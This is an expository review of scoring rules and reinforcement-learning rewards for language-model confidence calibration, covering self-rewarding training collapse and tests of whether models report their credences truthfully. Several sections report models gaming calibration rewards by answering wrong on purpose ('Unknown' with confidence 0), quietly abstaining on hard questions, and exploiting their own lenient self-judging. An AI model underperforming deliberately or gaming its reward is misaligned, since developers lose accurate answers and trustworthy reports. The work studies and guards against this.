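Layer 4 is the better guess because the layers next to it are likely answers. But she is more likely to be exactly right with layer 1, so paying her for confidence in being right draws her to the worse guess. A smaller prize would protect this choice but still distort choices between more evenly matched guesses. Pęski and Stewart prove that with at least four possible answers, no payment scheme for the question "was I right?" can remove this distortion in a task of this kind.

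They consider beliefs that make two choices equally good. The slightest difference in what she can earn from the follow-up question will then decide between them, so the follow-up has to be worth the same after either choice. This holds in the plain multiple-choice task, because two answers are equally good only if they are equally likely to be right. It can fail with partial credit, because two equally good guesses can have very different chances of being exactly right.

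Asking for the expected shortfall, which economists call expected regret, avoids this problem in every task. The shortfall is the payment for the best possible guess minus the payment for the guess she made. The first amount depends on where the oil is, not on her guess, so the guess with the smallest expected shortfall always has the highest expected payment. Asking what she expects to earn works for the same reason.

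Researchers often ask people how likely their estimate is to be within some distance of the truth, but Pęski and Stewart show that paying for the answer distorts the estimate. Paying people to report their probability of passing a test similarly distorts their test answers. In their deliberately extreme example, a test asks the same question four times, with four options, and a student passes by getting at least one right. If she gives a different answer each time, she is certain to get exactly one right, so she can report that she is certain to pass and collect the full reward for that report. If her best option has a 0.4 probability of being correct, choosing it every time would give her 1.6 correct answers on average.

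Pęski and Stewart find a similar flaw in an influential experiment on gender and competition by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund (2007), which paid people for correctly guessing their own rank in a group of four. Someone with little hope of coming first could do badly on purpose and guess "last". Pęski and Stewart show only that the payments rewarded this, not that anyone did it.

Their results assume that the researcher knows how the choice pays off, can see the facts afterwards, and asks for only one number. A researcher who could ask the student for probabilities for all four options would not need a special question, and could pay at random for either the answer or the probabilities. The need to see the facts matters more for the oil company. If the geologist picks the site herself, the company cannot pay her for a forecast of her regret without drilling the other site too. It can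 still ask what she expects from the site she chose and pay her with the mechanism above. Her chance of the prize would be 0.68 at A and 0.505 at B, so she would choose A and report 0.6.

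## Training language models on their own confidence

A language model trained to answer questions and state how likely it is to be right faces the same two decisions as the student who gained by choosing an answer she knew was wrong. It must decide what to answer and how confident to say it is. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a general version of this training in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. Software checks the answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the model with f(c) if it is right and g(c) if it is wrong.

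Unlike the geologist, who forecast wells that existed whatever she said, the model chooses which proposition its confidence is about, because "this answer is right" is a different proposition for each answer it could give.

### Adding a reward for being right

Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Suppose the reward is only the quadratic score, without the constant 1, which doesn't affect any choice. The reward for stating confidence c is then f(c) = −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and g(c) = −c² if it is wrong. A model that gives its best answer and states c = p has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 when p is 0.3. If it instead answers a maths question with "banana" and states a confidence of 0, it gets 0, the highest reward available. It would also get 0 for a right answer stated with certainty, but only if it were able to solve the question.

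Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved this problem by adding a reward of 1 for a right answer. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The best confidence is still c = p. An honest model's expected reward is now p², so it does best to choose the option most likely to succeed, like the geologist who earned 1 for oil on top of her score.

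The size of the added reward matters. If the score counts double, an honest model expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With p = 0.3 it is −0.12, so a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 pays better. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, this is the reward that the student had, which is why she gave up on a question she had a 0.4 chance of getting right. If the score has weight k, deliberate error pays whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, and it never pays if k is 1 or less.

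| Probability p that the best answer is right | Quadratic score alone | 1 for a right answer, plus the score | 1 for a right answer, plus twice the score | 1 for a right answer, plus the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, a model expects more reward from a deliberately wrong answer than from its best answer when the probability p that its best answer is right is below about 0.65. No fixed reward for being right completely removes this incentive, because the logarithmic penalty for giving a right answer very low confidence is unbounded. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum confidence and giving the score a small enough weight.

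### Rewards that a model cannot game

Tan and colleagues use the term confidence reward hacking for deliberate errors that make a model's confidence easier to get right. They call a reward scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- A higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers the reward for a wrong one.
- For every p, the expected reward is highest when c = p.
- The expected honest reward rises with p.

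A weaker version requires only that honesty and effort be rewarded at least as much as any alternative, so ties are allowed. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence c, meets this requirement. It gives the model no reason to make mistakes, but also no reason to state any particular confidence.

Tan and colleagues prove that a smooth scheme meets the weaker conditions exactly when there is a function h such that

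f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c)

with h never positive, and f at least as large as g as c approaches 0. If h is negative everywhere, the scheme also meets the strict conditions.

The proof uses two slopes. If the model changes its confidence c but not its answer, the slope of its expected reward is pf′(c) + (1 − p)g′(c), which equals (c − p)h(c). When h is negative, this slope is positive for c below p and negative for c above p, so the expected reward is highest at c = p. If the model's ability changes and its confidence stays equal to p, the slope of the expected reward is f(c) − g(c). Greater ability therefore increases the expected reward as long as a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with c and g falls, it is enough to check this at c = 0.

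Doubling the weight on the score fails that check, because a right answer given with a confidence of 0 then earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0. At the ordinary weight, both earn 0 and the scheme passes. The expected reward for honest reporting is still a convex curve, as for any proper scoring rule, but it must also never fall as the probability of a right answer rises.

Tan and colleagues also connect these schemes to a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold. Answering therefore scores better on average than declining only if p is above t. With p = 0.3, the average score for answering is 0.125 when t is 0.2 and −1.8 when t is 0.75.

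Suppose the model enters every quiz whose threshold t is below its stated confidence c. If we add up the results over all thresholds, weighting each by 2(1 − t), the total is exactly the reward in Damani and colleagues' scheme. This shows that the scheme can't be gamed, because a wrong answer earns less than staying out in every quiz. Tan and colleagues prove that any other non-negative weights also give a scheme meeting at least the weaker conditions, provided the totals are finite.

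### What the combined reward achieves

Damani and colleagues tested their scheme on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also trained it on 15,000 maths problems in separate runs.

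To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, found the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

| Training | Accuracy on the same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
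|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Before training, maths | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, correctness plus score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, the score greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was above 0.2, which is still large, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradict each other.

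A model could be perfectly calibrated by stating its average accuracy every time, but users couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues therefore also compared the model's confidence in right and wrong answers. After training for correctness only, a right HotpotQA answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence. After training with the combined reward, the right answer had the higher confidence in 69% of such pairs, counting ties as half.

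The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 without the analysis. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right did about as well on HotpotQA, with an error of 0.07, and equally well on maths, so the main advantage of the combined reward is that a single model can both answer questions and state its confidence.

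### Where models gave up on purpose

Tan and colleagues looked for deliberate errors by training three small models under rewards that can be gamed and rewards that cannot. They used two sets of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, one complete and one with two sources removed at random from each question. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 after training.

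| Reward | Does deliberate error ever pay? | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with sources removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer | No | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 42.0% |
| Quadratic score alone | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the score | No | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 41.7% |
| 1 for a right answer, plus twice the score | Yes | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% |
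| 1 for a right answer, plus the logarithmic score | Yes | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 9.5% |

Models trained on the quadratic score alone almost never gave a right answer. Doubling the score had the same effect on DeepMath-103K, where the final model was almost perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, with a calibration error of 0.005, but answered only 0.02% of questions correctly. In runs where the model gamed the reward, it typically answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

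On HotpotQA with sources removed, doubling the score lowered the model's accuracy more on hard questions (from 21.0% to 9.6%) than on easy ones (from 62.7% to 53.0%). This matches the theory, in which a deliberate error raises the expected reward only when the model is likely to be wrong anyway. The logarithmic score, which rewards deliberate error over a wider range of probabilities, lowered accuracy more.

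Yet neither reward caused much gaming on BigMath. Accuracy on hard BigMath problems was 31.9% under the doubled score and 32.3% under the correctness reward, even though the model would have received more reward under the doubled score by giving up on many of them. Tan and colleagues leave open when gaming appears, but from these figures it seems to depend partly on whether the model can tell easy questions from hard ones. On DeepMath-103K, the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. A model that is right 42% of the time and cannot tell the questions apart has an expected reward of −0.07 for answering under the doubled score, so it does better by giving up on every question. At the 67% accuracy seen on BigMath, such a model does better by answering every question.

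The other two models also gave mixed results. Qwen 3, with 4 billion parameters, gamed the doubled score on HotpotQA but showed no sign of gaming on DeepMath-103K. Google's small Gemma 4 E2B gamed the doubled score but not the logarithmic one.

Qwen 3's results on HotpotQA with sources removed show that selective gaming can be hard to notice. Another language model judged whether each response attempted an answer or abstained, and abstentions counted as wrong answers.

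| Qwen 3 (4B) | Accuracy: easy | Accuracy: medium | Accuracy: hard | Abstained: medium | Abstained: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% | 29% | 11% | 12% | 27% |
| 1 for a right answer | 67% | 43% | 21% | 2% | 6% |
| 1 for a right answer, plus the score | 66% | 40% | 19% | 12% | 25% |
| 1 for a right answer, plus twice the score | 65% | 32% | 14% | 32% | 53% |

Training with the doubled score improved the model's accuracy at every level of difficulty, but the model also learned to give up on half of the hard questions. A developer who compared the model only with its earlier version would see the improvement and might not notice the problem.

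### The price of an ungameable reward

Training with the ordinary combined reward left Qwen 3 abstaining about as often as before, while training for correctness almost eliminated abstention. The way the rewards are calculated may explain the difference. If the model has a 5% chance of being right, trying earns an average of 0.05 under the correctness reward but only 0.05², or 0.0025, under the combined one. The model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, but it also gains very little by attempting very hard questions. Halving the weight of the score would raise the expected reward for trying to about 0.026, but it would also weaken the incentive to state the right confidence. Gemma's abstention rates do not follow this pattern closely, so this is at most part of the explanation.

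Some non-hackable schemes also penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the model's stated confidence. On DeepMath-103K, it produced a calibration error of 0.027, but accuracy was only 26.4%, compared with 42.4% under the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues suggest that such a scheme favours cautious responses early in training, when the model is overconfident. Cautious responses are less often right, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from. The proof shows that the best possible behaviour is honest and accurate, but it doesn't show that training will find that behaviour quickly.

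Training can also settle on the wrong confidence simply because the model misreads the scale. In several runs that Tan and colleagues discarded and repeated, Qwen 2.5 stated a confidence of about 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 for hundreds of steps, while its accuracy improved. In one response, it said that the answer came directly from one of the sources, then gave a confidence of 10. It had probably read the scale as 0 to 10. The number a model states can therefore differ from everything else it writes about its certainty, whether or not it has a credence of its own, which the next section discusses.

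### Paying for certainty without checking the answer

All the rewards so far need someone to know the right answers. In 2025, several groups tried to train models without those answers by rewarding the model's own certainty. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called Intuitor. As a language model writes, it gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Intuitor rewards self-certainty, which measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the response. *No Free Lunch* (2025) groups self-certainty with several related measures, all of which are highest when the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation.

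A second approach rewards agreement among a model's answers. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. If a is the share of answers that match, the average reward is a, which does not depend on p.

In the geologist example's terms, these rewards are a v(q) that rises towards certainty, with no score to offset it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that under majority voting, each round of training can multiply the odds of the most common answer by up to a fixed factor, and the next round starts from the result. The same process would make a wishful thinker certain if she calculated her penalty from her most recent belief. If a model answers a question with 41 in 40% of its attempts and with 42 in 35%, doubling the odds of 41 ten times raises its share above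 99.8%, even if the right answer is 42.

He and colleagues prove that the most common answer's share approaches 1, provided that the same answer stays the most common and every round raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result and also concludes that training will reinforce the most common answer even if it is wrong.

### Early gains

Despite this, the first results were good. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor matched training with correct answers on mathematics, and sometimes did better on other tasks such as writing code. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by majority vote over 32 attempts at each problem. Its accuracy on three competition tests not used in training peaked at about double its starting level. On two of three training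 sets, this peak matched training with correct answers.

Part of the gain comes from sharpening, which makes a model give its most common answer more often. If a model is right in 60% of its attempts at a problem, its most common answer is right, and training it to agree with that answer moves its accuracy on the problem from 60% towards 100%. The model can improve this way without new knowledge, as long as its most common answers are right more often than its average attempt.

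Models may also learn more than that from the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compared how a model's parameters change when it is trained on majority-vote labels and when it is trained on an answer key. On five models, the average changes pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. On problems outside the training set where the majority answer was initially wrong, it became right about three times as often as repeated sampling alone would produce. Training with the answer key still gave better final results.

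Rewarding a model for certainty can even improve its calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports such an improvement on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, with no loss of accuracy. This can happen when a model's confident answers are mostly right, because greater certainty then brings its confidence closer to its accuracy.

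### Collapse

With longer training, the gains usually disappear. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 difficult maths problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while the self-assigned reward jumped. In the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Always giving the same answer earns the maximum reward, because the reward measures how often the model's answers to a problem match.

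*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that self-certainty rewards led to collapse in every setting tested, and that majority voting succeeded only with models specialised in mathematics. He et al. compared five rewards of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B, and accuracy rose and then fell under all of them. A reward for the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy declined more slowly under majority voting and self-certainty.

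| Study | Model | Training problems | Course under majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | Peak at 400–600 steps, then decline |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, most stable settings | DAPO | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO | Collapse by step 200 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | DAPO | Collapse by step 40 |
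| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen2.5-3B | Science questions | Gains, then collapse after 500 steps |

Sharpening alone does not explain these falls in accuracy. If the model became certain of the answer to which it originally gave the highest probability on each problem, its accuracy would rise to the share of problems on which that answer was right and stay there. Accuracy can fall to almost nothing only if the most probable answers change, which the theorem of He and colleagues rules out by assumption.

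*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the change to how problems affect one another in training. A parameter update that makes an answer more likely on one problem also shifts the model's answers to others. Part of this shift is common to all the problems, and it accumulates. In experiments, removing the common part prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. Collapse was also worse with more training problems and with models that were less certain at the start.

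### What delays the collapse

This account fits an experiment in which He and colleagues varied the number of training problems but always trained for 600 steps. Performance stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, accuracy fell while the self-assigned reward kept rising. They also trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all of the initial majority votes were wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers to those problems, yet still improved on two competition tests.

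Small problem sets are safer partly because the model stops changing once its attempts at each problem agree. The attempts then all earn the same reward, which gives the training algorithm no basis for adjusting the model. Shafayat and colleagues saw this on a set of 30 competition problems, where the model settled on one answer to each and its accuracy stayed high. In a large set, there are always more problems on which the model's attempts differ, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to make them agree.

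Whether training collapses also depends on the starting model. When He and colleagues trained on DAPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model kept its rewards more than 80% accurate throughout, while the ordinary version collapsed. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues therefore propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training. Changes to the training settings, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, mostly affected when a model collapsed rather than whether it did.

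Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One per cent of the dataset was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They took the majority votes once, from the starting model, and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented the collapse for at least three passes through the data. Picking the problems on which the model agreed with itself most worked as well as picking them with an answer key.

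Fixed labels work for the same reason that fixed probabilities kept the hopeful geologist from becoming certain. The labels may be wrong, but they don't change when the model's answers change, so the model no longer earns the full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

### The effect of an outside check

The non-hackable scheme would not have prevented the collapse, because its guarantee depends on who marks the answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer kept the reward of Damani and colleagues but counted an answer as right if it matched the model's own majority vote. If a is the probability of a match, the expected honest reward is a² instead of p². The model still does best to report its true confidence, c = a. But that confidence is now about agreement, and the model can raise a to 1 by always giving the same answer, so the reward encourages it to be predictable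 instead of finding the answer most likely to be right.

When an answer key determines the reward, the model cannot change which answers are right, so it can raise its expected reward only by finding better answers and accurately stating how likely they are to be right. When the model assigns its own reward, training changes both the model and the standard used to judge it, as with the geologist who judged each credence by the probabilities she would have if she held it.

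The check can also come from software. He and colleagues point to programs that run code against tests and to proof checkers, which are as reliable for a strong model as for a weak one. They also tested a case in between, using puzzles in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Because solutions are hard to find but easy to check, they had the model judge its own and used its verdicts as the reward. The accuracy of the rewards dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own leniency, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles it solved kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of two wordings of the request for a verdict. The model supplied the verdicts, but arithmetic determined whether they were right,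 and the model was good enough at arithmetic to judge correctly most of the time.

Tan and colleagues warn that errors in an outside check may affect the confidence a model learns to state. If the checking software wrongly rejects one right answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one, a model whose answer is certainly right gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.9. The reward elicits the probability that the checker will accept the answer, which equals the probability that the answer is right only if the checker makes no mistakes.

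## Whether a trained model reports the credences it has

A model trained to state how likely its answer is to be accepted can give useful reports without believing anything. We have to say what would count as a language model's credence before we can ask whether those reports are truthful.

### Four candidates for a credence

Suppose a model has read the seismic survey and we want to know its credence that there is oil. We could ask it for a number, or ask whether there is oil and look up the probability it gives to "yes" as the next token. We could offer it bets, or ask it whether to drill, and work out which probability would explain its choices. Or we could search its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a pattern that tracks how likely it takes a claim to be.

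None of these is a perfect measure. The stated number is the report itself, so if we defined it as the credence, every report would be truthful. The probability of "yes" also depends on wording, since a model that is sure of the answer might split its probability between "yes" and "definitely". Choices depend on the model's preferences as well as its credences, so the identification problem arises here too.

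Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that the usual bets and scoring rules do not work on language models, because we can promise a model money but cannot pay it, and it may not care about money anyway. Rewards in training, by contrast, change the model whether or not it cares about anything. Promises in a prompt do seem to have little effect on strong models. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for medical probabilities, with and without telling them that their answers would be scored by squared error. Telling GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about the scoring changed their answers about as much as repeating the question did. It changed the answers of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, considerably more.

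Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the model, where researchers can read and alter every number. They propose four standards for calling an internal pattern a belief:

- Accuracy: the pattern mostly marks true claims as true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and does not change when someone rephrases a claim.
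- Uniformity: the same way of reading the pattern works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern to decide what to write.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and meeting one is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe, a small separate model that reads activations, to tell true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also not enough, because a pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe would follow nearly the same logic as one that tracks truth.

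Researchers can test whether a model uses the pattern by changing it and seeing whether the model's answers also change. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this by altering activations that seemed to mark a statement as true. They also found that the pattern differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence that it is not uniform across statements.

### How far the candidates agree

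In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could account for many different answers from a model. They used 500 cases from each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts, three about the probability of the event and thirteen that required a decision.

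Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt set the threshold for acting at a probability of 1/3, another described missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and another was a bet that won 2 points or lost 1. An agent that maximises its expected score should have the same threshold in all three. The bet is a useful test for the running example because an agent with a credence of 0.3 expects to lose 0.1 points and should refuse, while one with a credence of 0.4 expects to gain 0.2 and should accept.

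Smolin and Wilder then estimated one hidden credence for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, predictions from a single stated probability improved on guessing by over 90% as much as predictions from all the other answers together. Weaker models were much less consistent, and many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent instruction.

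Of the three models whose action thresholds Smolin and Wilder examined, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to acting at the thresholds it was given. These results are some evidence against a simple kind of misreporting, in which a model reports credences 10 percentage points higher than those it holds but acts on the ones it holds. If told to act above 33%, such a model would start acting only once its report passed about 43%. But if training had shifted the model's decisions along with its reports, it would still start acting when its reports passed the instructed thresholds.

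Yamin and colleagues asked whether a model's stated probability includes all the relevant information the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients have it more often than the rest, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probabilities left out.

The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. The table shows how much knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduces squared prediction error, averaged over the four tasks.

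| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

A stronger stated belief should also make the matching decision more likely. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, six were compatible with a weaker version of it, and one violated it. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that passes both tests behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent that holds the stated probabilities. They add that a skilled deceiver could pass too. A model that always adds 0.1 to its credence when reporting it could also pass, because its reports would still contain all its information and rise with its credence. An observer could explain its choices equally well by a higher credence and different preferences.

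Other comparisons are less favourable to stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. After calibration, token probabilities were more closely tied to being right. Stated confidence therefore does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use but less well on accuracy. It may also reflect something besides credence, since a decision to commit depends on how bad a mistake would be.

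Researchers disagree about which signal is better overall. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some studies that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probabilities and others that favour agreement among repeated answers. It finds that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are the same.

There is also evidence that a model represents its stated confidence separately from its internal estimate of whether it is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two explanations of stated confidence. The model may be reading out token probabilities, or it may be making a further judgement of how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises work that favours the second explanation, in which the model computes its confidence while writing the answer, stores it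 nearby and retrieves it when asked. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie in perpendicular directions in the activations. A change along one direction doesn't affect the other signal, so training could in principle change the confidence a model states without changing its internal estimate of whether it is right.

### Testing for a stable prior

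If a model's credences come from conditioning on a stable prior, then by conservation of expected evidence, the expected change in any credence, calculated from the model's current credences, is zero (the martingale property). A violation is evidence against such conditioning, but an agent that ignored all evidence would also satisfy the property, so satisfying it doesn't prove that a model is conditioning.

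The simplest test is to ask a model how likely each possible piece of evidence is and what its credence would be after seeing it. The average of those credences, weighted by the probability of the evidence, should equal the model's present credence, as it did for the geologist's second seismic test. Yamin and colleagues asked language models for these numbers about a patient, with a not yet revealed attribute as the evidence. The models' averages were usually much further from their present credences than was the case for a simple statistical model trained on the data. No language model was consistently best, and those whose decisions fitted their reports well did not necessarily do well on this test.

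In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) let models generate the new evidence themselves. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 tosses of a biased coin and had it continue the sequence. The model invents these tosses, so they add no information about the coin. Averaged over many continuations, the chance of heads should be the same on the first invented toss as on the last.

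With 25 invented tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 tosses, more models drifted outside the range. Most also failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records. Falck and colleagues call this drift introspective hallucination, because a model's predictions change in response to its own answers.

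Long sequences are a harsh test, as Falck and colleagues point out, because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of a lapse on each toss has a 22% chance of at least one lapse in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The models are also old. But accumulated lapses are a less plausible explanation for the failures on short sequences.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context, and calculated the probability it gave each option each time. On average, these probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt already included five answers the model had given independently, most of the drift disappeared.

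Kim and colleagues note that settled averages are necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. They suggest that the model infers its uncertainty from its earlier answers. It may also just be continuing the pattern in those answers. Either way, the settled probabilities differ from the ones a user gets by asking once.

### Predictable changes of mind

The third kind of test tracks a model's belief as it reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examines six models' reasoning about forecasting questions, debates from a forum where people invite challenges to their views, and decisions on whether to accept research papers. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the next change in belief from the current belief. It should be zero if the direction of the change is unpredictable,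 and it is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall.

| Subject | Average score for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 |
| Forum debates | 0.103 |

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. Each score is a slope for a single step, and the effect can compound over several steps. Suppose a model has a score of 0.1 and no tendency to move from 0.5. Starting at 0.7, it would be at 0.72 after one step and 0.82 after five. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score across all experiments only from 0.075 to 0.072.

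This test is harder to interpret than the one with invented coin tosses, because conservation of expected evidence applies to an agent's expectations under its own probabilities, whereas He, Shirado and colleagues averaged over real questions. Suppose a cautious model has stable but badly calibrated priors, starting at 0.6 on questions where the answer is "yes" 80% of the time and at 0.4 on questions where it is "yes" 20% of the time. Good evidence would on average raise its credence from 0.6 and lower it from 0.4, giving a positive score even if the model conditions perfectly.

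That explanation fits the forecasting results poorly. The cautious model should become more accurate as it moves, but higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. He, Shirado and colleagues did not find the same relationship for paper acceptance. Random errors in GPT-4o's scoring can't explain the positive slopes either, because they would make the slopes negative. But GPT-4o scored expressed belief, and writing may become more assertive towards the end of an argument without any change in credence.

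Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs need to be stable over time, and hesitate to demand stability while training is changing a model's parameters. A stable prior in the sense used here does require stability over time, at least against changes that come from reward. All of these tests apply to a model after training, when its parameters are fixed, so a model could pass every one even if training had moved its prior from 0.3 to 0.4.

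### What feedback on answers cannot settle

Even if a model has stable credences, training may not teach it to report them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a model that answers questions by saying what it thinks is the case, without giving a probability. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the model considers most probable, so their "honest" is close to our "truthful". A geologist with a credence of 0.3 in oil answers honestly if she says "dry", although she will be wrong at three in ten such sites.

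One of their examples is a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats their call, he is honest but occasionally wrong. A second referee has perfect linesmen but thinks they have taken bribes, so he overrules them. He is also honest, but he is wrong because he misunderstands his situation.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide when the available information singles out the right answer and the model is capable enough. Capability matters because, by an earlier theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, an agent that can act nearly optimally under any change to its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. An agent whose causal model is accurate enough gives the right answer a credence above one half, so its honest answer is the true one.

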